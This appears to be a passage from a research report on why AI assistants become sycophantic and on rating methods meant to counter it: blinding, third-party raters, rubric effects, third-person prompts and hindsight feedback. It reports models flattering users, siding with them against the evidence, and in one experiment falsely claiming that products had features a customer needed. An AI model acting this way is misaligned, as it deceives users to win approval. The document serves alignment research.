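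Users also apply their own standards. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 people, nearly all technical users, what they looked for when they tried out a model. Of these, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with their own way of working. An outsider can check correctness and clarity, but only the user knows how well an answer fits into their work.

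Still, users' choices are far from a perfect record of what they want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

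A simple model can estimate how much noise this implies. Suppose each user has a settled preference and picks the response that fits it with probability p on each occasion. They choose the same response twice if both choices fit the preference or neither does, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8. Under this model, one choice in five goes against the user's settled preference. The real rate may be lower, because some users may have changed their minds and others may have moved to "about the same". The estimate is also rough because it comes from only ten people.

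Noise in users' ratings is a smaller problem than users' liking for flattery, because more ratings will average the noise out if users err equally in both directions. A company that replaces users with strangers may remove the bias but lose information that the users had, and it can't recover that information by hiring more strangers who lack the same facts.

Outside raters have to be paid, while users press the thumbs-up button for free. Outside raters also have to read the conversation, and users who know that a contractor may read it might share less with the assistant, especially about the personal matters where sycophancy can do the most damage.

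### Experts disagree about endorsement too

A domain expert is as detached from the user as any other stranger and can also tell whether the praise is deserved. An accountant would see at once that the sock business loses money on each customer. But the accountant can't know about two profitable companies that the user never mentioned, and might apply professional opinions that other accountants don't share.

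Expertise seems to help least when raters judge sycophancy itself. Chi and colleagues recruited two clinically trained raters, who coded 60 responses without knowing how the researchers had prompted the model. The raters agreed well about how much a response comforted the poster (a kappa of 0.80) and fairly well about how much it offered another way of seeing the situation (0.69). They agreed much less about endorsement (0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64).

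That weak agreement makes the lay readers' 60% detection rate look worse than it should. The researchers counted a case of endorsement only if both experts had marked it, so each expert caught every case by definition. A third expert would probably have missed some. When the researchers compared average scores, the average of about three lay readers agreed with the experts' average at 0.41, nearly the same as the agreement between the two experts. An average is less noisy than one person's score, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a company should test whether a few ordinary readers could do an expert's job before paying for experts throughout.

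Experts would presumably have a larger advantage in a field with firmer answers, such as accounting or medicine. Companies could reserve experts for prompts where a claim needs checking.

### Automated judges and their rubrics

An automated judge costs little per response and isn't the person being praised. It may still have learned a preference for flattery from the human ratings used in its training, and its rubric can also introduce one.

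To test the effect of rubrics, Bhattacharjee and colleagues took a list of 3,602 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and selected 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favor sycophantic responses. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value. Some of the rubrics still favored sycophancy. The one for supportiveness penalized responses that "challenge the user's position", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

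Each value also had a second rubric that suppressed it by favoring its opposite. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately under each of the 40 rubrics. For every prompt, the model wrote several responses, the judge scored them, and training made those scoring above the group's average more common. After 1,000 steps, the researchers measured how often each version agreed with a user when it shouldn't have.

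| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasized | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

The gap between emphasized and suppressed rubrics averaged 2.95 percentage points, reached 5.98 for supportiveness, and went in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, and showed no sign of leveling off, so longer training might have widened it.

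For a company adding a supportive criterion to a neutral rubric, the relevant comparison is between the emphasized and neutral figures, which differ by only 2 points. The researchers also picked values that were likely to cause trouble. When they tried 20 random values, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can reward sycophancy, but not that rubrics usually do. The neutral judge's 38% is more concerning, because changing the rubric moved the model only slightly away from that figure.

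Automated judges seem to do better when they look for a specific behavior than when they guess what a user would like. Chi and colleagues gave two language-model judges detailed definitions of endorsement, and the judges' scores matched the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, by contrast, GPT-5.2 predicted users' clear preferences only 58% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the response written without personal information. Under the noisy-choice model above, a judge who knew users' settled preferences would match about 85% of their strong choices, so noise in the users' answers explains only part of GPT-5.2's errors.

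Giving the judge the user's personal details didn't solve the problem. The judge chose the response that drew on them in 67% of cases, while the users themselves chose it in 45%. A public reward model with access to the same details chose it in 81%. Both the judge and the reward model seem to have treated personal detail as a merit in itself. Such details can also make assistants more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 points.

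*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reached much closer agreement with users, at 73%, by training a model on other users' choices. This brings back the original problem, because a model that learns from addressed users can also learn how much they like compliments.

### A test that would settle the matter

The comparison that Rehani and colleagues called for would be fairly simple to run. People would submit something of their own they care about, such as a business plan or a short story, and ask an assistant for feedback. The experimenters would prepare two versions of the response, identical except for one sentence, which would be an unearned compliment in one version and a neutral sentence of the same length in the other, since raters also tend to reward length. The person who submitted the work and a matched stranger would then each choose between the two versions, shown in random order.

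The stranger should match the author in background, experience and, where the response takes a position, opinion. Otherwise a difference between their ratings might come from their beliefs rather than from whom the response addresses. A separate set of pairs should vary agreement instead of praise, because the same remedy can affect the two differently.

The preference data give a rough idea of the gap to look for. The more agreeable response won about 59% of decided comparisons in Chatbot Arena, whose voters are addressed users, and 52.5% in Community Alignment, where most annotators probably weren't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

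n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

comparisons, where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. With 0.59 and 0.525, n is about 910. A smaller gap would need many more. If authors chose the compliment 60% of the time and strangers 55%, as in the earlier sock business example, the test would need about 1,530 comparisons per group.

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but those made by the same person may not be. If each rater makes m comparisons and any two of that rater's choices have a correlation of ρ, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten comparisons per rater and a modest correlation of 0.05, the 910 comparisons in each group become about 1,320, which takes 132 raters. Having authors and strangers judge the same pairs would reduce that number somewhat if their choices are positively correlated.

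Other raters can judge the same pairs of responses, including experts, automated judges, and strangers asked to imagine they are the user. The strangers' choices would show whether imagining this brings the bias back. A separate panel should also score the submitted work, and some pairs should include a deserved compliment, to show whether any difference between users' and other raters' choices arises because users know themselves better.

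### Dividing the rating

A company can use different raters for different questions. Users know whether a response met their need, while third parties are better placed to judge whether it was accurate and whether its praise was earned. Peck and Levashina suggested a similar division for job interviews. Chi and colleagues propose something close to it for emotional support, in which users report whether a response felt helpful and automated judges apply criteria based on clinical knowledge, on a large scale, to identify what it actually did. They haven't tested whether training on such a combination makes a model less sycophantic.

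A pleased user may answer every question more generously, so the separation will be imperfect. Suppose the compliment on the sock business plan raises the user's score for "met my need" by 0.41, and the company subtracts a penalty D whenever a third party marks the praise as unearned. Suppose also that third parties catch 60% of unearned praise and wrongly flag 14% of responses without any, which are the lay readers' rates for endorsement. The flattering response then loses 0.60D on average and the plain one loses 0.14D. To cancel the compliment's advantage, the difference of 0.46D must equal 0.41, so D must be about 0.89. That is more than twice the points the compliment added, and one plain response in seven would lose the same amount by mistake. Better detection would allow a smaller penalty, which is a reason to use trained readers or a well-tested automated judge as the third party.

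The company could instead use the third party's judgment as a filter, and compare users' ratings only among the responses that passed. A response could then no longer make up for a false statement by being charming, but any flattery the third party missed would still raise the user's rating by the full amount.

Either method would sometimes penalize true praise, because the third party doesn't know what the user knows. Users could partly fix this by adding facts when they submit their ratings. For example, someone who has built two profitable companies could say so, and the third party could then reconsider whether a compliment on their business instinct was unearned.

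## Hiding information from the rater and delaying the rating

A company can also keep the same raters but change what they see or when they rate. In a blinded comparison, the organizers hide a fact that could bias the rater, usually the name of the model that answered, as Chatbot Arena does. Hiding the name does not reduce the effect of flattery on ratings.

### What a company can hide

| Hidden fact | Can the company hide it from the addressed user? | Effect on the reward for sycophancy |
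|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | Yes | None, though the model's reputation no longer affects the choice |
| Who wrote the work under review | No | Raters can't favor praise for being kind to the author |
| What the user believes | No | Raters can't favor a response for matching the user's belief, but may favor it for matching their own |
| Which side of a dispute the user is on | No | Raters can't favor a response for taking the user's side |
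| The praise itself | Yes, by deleting it before the user compares the responses | Praise can't affect the choice |

Users know whether they wrote an essay, what they believe and which side of a quarrel they are on, so a company can hide those facts only from third-party raters.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) had two people check an automated judge's sycophancy labels without knowing, as is usual, which model had written each response. This kept the raters' opinions of particular companies out of the labels. But they still read the user's own account of the quarrel, so a rater who likes to see users comforted could still have favored comforting responses.

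Hiding authorship takes more work, because the responses can give it away. A review that begins "You've written a wonderful essay" reveals that the person asking wrote it, so someone has to edit the reviews as well as the prompt. Raters also need some facts about the author to rate fairly, since a review that suits a twelve-year-old would be a poor one for a journalist. The company can tell raters the author's age and purpose without revealing that the author is the person asking.

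### An essay and two reviews

Suppose a student asks an assistant to review a scholarship essay, and the assistant writes two reviews. Both point out that the conclusion repeats the introduction. Review A opens by calling the student a gifted writer, which nothing in the essay supports. Review B has no praise, but it also catches a wrong date. Suppose catching the date is worth 0.4 to every rater, on the same scale as the reward scores in earlier examples.

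The student's enjoyment of the praise is worth 0.6, so review A scores 0.2 higher. A reader who is blind to authorship sees the essay without learning who asked for the review, and both reviews refer to "the writer". Praise of a stranger may still be pleasant to read, so suppose it is worth 0.2 to this reader. For another reader, the company deletes the opening praise, so the reviews differ only on the date.

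| Rater | Value of the praise | Review A's lead | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who wrote the essay | 0.6 | +0.2 | 55% |
| Reader blind to authorship | 0.2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Reader who sees no praise | 0 | −0.4 | 40% |

The more accurate review gets the higher rating under both kinds of blinding. If the assistant started out equally likely to write either review, training with β = 0.1 would lead it to write review A, the less accurate one, 88% of the time using the student's ratings, 12% using the blind reader's ratings, and 2% using ratings from the reader who saw no praise.

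The student could also rate the reviews with the praise deleted. This may work better than warning them about flattery, since they would still see the praise after a warning. It is also more direct than Arena's correction for style.

Deleting praise before raters see a review removes the reward for it but doesn't add a penalty. If an assistant already opens most of its reviews with compliments, ratings of the edited reviews won't train it to stop. The company would need a separate penalty for unearned praise.

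Deletion also removes encouragement that the student has earned. Suppose review A had said that the opening anecdote works well and should stay. That praise is also advice, because a student who hears only about faults might cut the best paragraph. If the company deletes all praise before rating, a review that identifies the essay's strengths scores no higher than one that ignores them. The assistant could gradually stop mentioning strengths, especially if mentioning them leaves less room to list faults.

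The company could delete only the praise that the essay doesn't support, but someone would have to identify it, and lay readers aren't very good at spotting sycophancy. A cruder rule would delete praise of the writer and keep praise of particular passages. It would remove the remark about being a gifted writer and keep the one about the anecdote, but it would also keep false praise of a weak paragraph.

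### Changing one fact about the user

Before taking the trouble to hide a fact from raters, a company would want to know whether it influences them. Researchers have a simple way to test this in AI models. They keep the work the same, change one statement about the user, and compare the model's responses.

Sharma and colleagues did this in the test of 2023 assistants described earlier. In some prompts the user liked the text or had written it, and in others the user disliked it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether the assistant's comments were more positive than those it gave when the user expressed no view. If "I really like it" led to more positive comments on 80% of texts and "I really dislike it" did so on 20%, the sycophancy score would be the difference, 60 points. The assistants were also harsher on texts the user disliked. Those models are now outdated, but in Naveed and Fain's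 tests the newer GPT-5.4-mini still favored work the user liked.

For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues changed which side of a quarrel the user was on. They took 1,591 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. They then asked 11 models to judge both versions. On average, the models cleared the narrator in both versions for 48% of the posts. They agreed with Reddit both times for only 24%, clearing the original poster and blaming the other person.

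GPT-5 cleared both narrators in 22% of cases and agreed with Reddit both times in 73%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared both least often, at 15%, but that figure overstates their consistency, because Claude failed to give a usable verdict on at least one version in 51% of cases and Gemini blamed both narrators in 27%.

GPT-4o wrote all the retold versions, which weakens the test. If GPT-4o played down what the narrator had done, a model could reasonably clear both people, because it would be judging two different stories. The models were more comforting toward the retold versions than toward the originals, and Cheng and colleagues mention the machine-written text as a possible reason.

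Klem and Peters repeated the test on 1,000 of these pairs with newer models, using both the consumer websites and the developer interfaces. Sycophantic verdicts were 24 percentage points more common on ChatGPT's website than through its developer interface. DeepSeek showed the reverse, clearing both narrators 43% of the time on its website and 82% through its developer interface. Chance variation is unlikely to explain such differences, since three attempts on the website gave the same result for 91% of the pairs. A company that audits its assistant should therefore test the version its users see. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project that examined the benchmark itself, found less of this sycophancy in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

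### Testing raters and reward models the same way

These experiments measure how assistants behave, but a company could use the same method to test whether its raters reward sycophancy. For each version of a quarrel, the company would prepare one response that supports the narrator and one that blames them. Each rater would see only one version, so nobody would notice the change.

Let m be the reward for supporting the person who is in the right, and b the extra reward for supporting whoever is telling the story. The log-odds of choosing the supportive response are then

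narrator in the right: b + m

narrator in the wrong: b − m

Half the sum of the two log-odds gives b. Suppose raters choose the supportive response 80% of the time when the narrator is in the right and 45% of the time when the narrator is in the wrong. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.20, so b is about 0.59 and m about 0.79. These raters care who is right, but they also reward taking the user's side. The calculation assumes that both accounts are equally persuasive, so people from each side should write them.

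Users can also rate responses addressed to them, even though nobody can hide from them which side is theirs. For example, two roommates who have quarreled can each describe the quarrel to the assistant and rate the responses to their own account.

A company can test a reward model in the same way, using the difference between its scores for the two responses in place of the log-odds. It can also test the effect of authorship. Suppose the model scores a review with praise 0.6 above an otherwise identical one when the prompt includes "I wrote this essay", but only 0.2 above it when the prompt includes "I did not write this essay". Authorship then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 reward for praise, and hiding it would leave the other 0.2. The company has to compare these gaps, not the raw scores. Some of the 0.4 may be sensible, since an author might need a gentler review than a stranger does.

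In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how a user's stated opinion affects five public reward models. For each model, they kept only questions on which it scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time.

One reward model based on Llama preferred the user's wrong answer 58% of the time but almost never made a mistake when the user suggested the right one, so it seems to have favored agreement with the user. An older model, DeBERTa, preferred wrong suggestions 63% of the time, but it also missed the correct answer 40% of the time when the user suggested it. Any added opinion seems to have disrupted its scoring, so the 63% figure overstates its preference for agreement.

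Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by subtracting a pattern associated with agreement from the reward models' internal activations. This couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. Hiding the user's suggestion would have prevented every error on these questions, because the researchers had chosen questions that the reward models got right without it. But on harder questions, hiding it would also remove correct hints.

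### Rewriting the prompt

A milder option is to keep the prompt's content but change who seems to be speaking. Cheng and colleagues rewrote their prompts in the third person, so that "I" became "someone" or "he", and reran all 11 models. The table gives the average results. All figures except those in the last row are percentage points above the rate for human replies.

| Behavior | Original prompt | Third-person prompt |
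|---|---|---|
| Comforting, general advice | 50 | 40 |
| Hedging, general advice | 63 | 48 |
| Accepting the user's framing, general advice | 28 | 25 |
| Comforting, poster in the wrong | 50 | 38 |
| Hedging, poster in the wrong | 57 | 39 |
| Accepting the user's framing, poster in the wrong | 34 | 44 |
| Clearing both narrators | 48% | 54% |

The models comforted and hedged less, but they more often accepted the framing of posters who were in the wrong and more often found both narrators not at fault. Qwen's rate rose from 62% to 98%, which accounts for about half of the last increase. Some models also kept addressing the reader as "you", as if the person in the story were still the one asking.

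Changing the pronouns hides who is asking, but the story still contains only what one side chose to tell. That is probably why the models became less comforting but judged the quarrel no more accurately. A third-party rater who reads "someone" instead of "I" would have the same one-sided account.

The method works better when the sycophantic pressure comes from a single stated opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models were consistently less sycophantic when the prompt attributed an opinion to someone else rather than to the user, whatever level of expertise that person claimed. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), Hong, Byun and colleagues reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in a debate setting by having the model adopt a third-person perspective.

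The reason third-person wording has this effect isn't settled. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which studied models that simulate survey respondents, lists three possible explanations that its experiments couldn't separate. The model may be less likely to treat the question as a test of itself, less inclined to agree with the user, or more inclined to predict what people in general would answer.

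Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to answer as if they had not seen the user's opinion. They recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, then added a sentence in which the user favored a wrong option and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. This made Google's Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash models less sycophantic without making them less accurate on ordinary questions. Training on answers from an older, weaker model generally worked less well.

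This approach needs no human rater, so nobody's preference for agreement can affect the training. But the model learns to repeat whatever it would have said without the user's opinion, including its mistakes. The training questions also had right answers, and the users' opinions were irrelevant to them. In other conversations, what the user says can be relevant. For example, when a user says they have already tried the obvious solution, the assistant should change its answer.

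Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used the same idea to build a better judge. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria for scoring responses, one of which was sycophancy. A judge can't easily recognize sycophancy in a single response, because the assistant might have agreed with the user anyway. So they also show the judge new responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion in it, and the judge scores how much the substance has changed.

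The researchers then had three models rank responses according to the constitution, and estimated how much each criterion contributed to the rankings. Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own weight in the reward, the researchers could see this and penalize it instead. They trained each model on the responses that scored highest, then asked it to rate the same text on a five-point scale after the user claimed to like or dislike it. With a strong enough penalty, the gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, even for arguments, which weren't in the training data. Some of the gap remained, partly because the judge sometimes missed sycophancy.

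### Rating after the consequences

Blinding hides information from the rater, while delaying the rating can give the rater more information. A user who rates a response immediately has to guess how useful it will be, and the response can influence that guess.

Suppose that launching the sock business is worth +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, not launching is worth 0, and the true chance of success is 10%. After the plain response, the user estimates the chance at 20% and doesn't launch. After the compliment, the user estimates it at 60% and launches, expecting an average result of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The compliment therefore scores 0.2 higher than the plain response if users rate the result they expect, but 0.8 lower on average if they rate the actual result, because the true average is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

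Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the later rating hindsight feedback. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so they simulate the consequences and show them to the rater. The simulation must not depend on what the assistant told the user, or the assistant could earn a better rating by distorting the simulation. It can be somewhat inaccurate, though. If it put the sock business's chance of success at 30%, launching would still average −0.4 and the compliment would still get the lower rating. An estimate above 50% would give the compliment the higher rating.

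The researchers trained shopping assistants that knew the prices and features of three products. Customers could learn these details only by asking. A language model played the customers, predicted what would happen after each purchase and supplied the ratings. Training used 10,000 comparisons. When the model rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value to customers fell. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed.

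They then tested the trained assistants on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked about the products. After deciding whether to buy one, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The value score was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

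| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, customers rated the assistant that served them worse slightly higher than the other one. Collecting more ratings at that point wouldn't have solved this, because the customers lacked the information they needed.

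The experiment mainly tested false claims rather than flattery. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the version trained on hindsight ratings 66.7%. These differences are small compared with those in the shopping task. People who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before rating the assistant a second time, so they couldn't penalize it for talking them out of a good purchase.

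Rating in hindsight can lower the reward for a compliment only if the compliment changes what the user does. If the student would revise the essay the same way without the praise, the result is the same and the praise may keep its reward. Outcomes are also harder to interpret outside a shopping experiment. A student who doesn't win the scholarship can't tell whether the review was at fault, and one who wins may give the flattering review too much credit. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

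The benefit of a delayed rating probably comes from new information rather than the wait itself. In this experiment, the second rating came soon after the first, once buyers had new information. In Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment, people waited three days without learning anything new, and the flattering store became more popular. A company that plans to ask the student to rate the reviews again a week later should therefore ask after something informative has happened, such as a teacher marking the revised essay.
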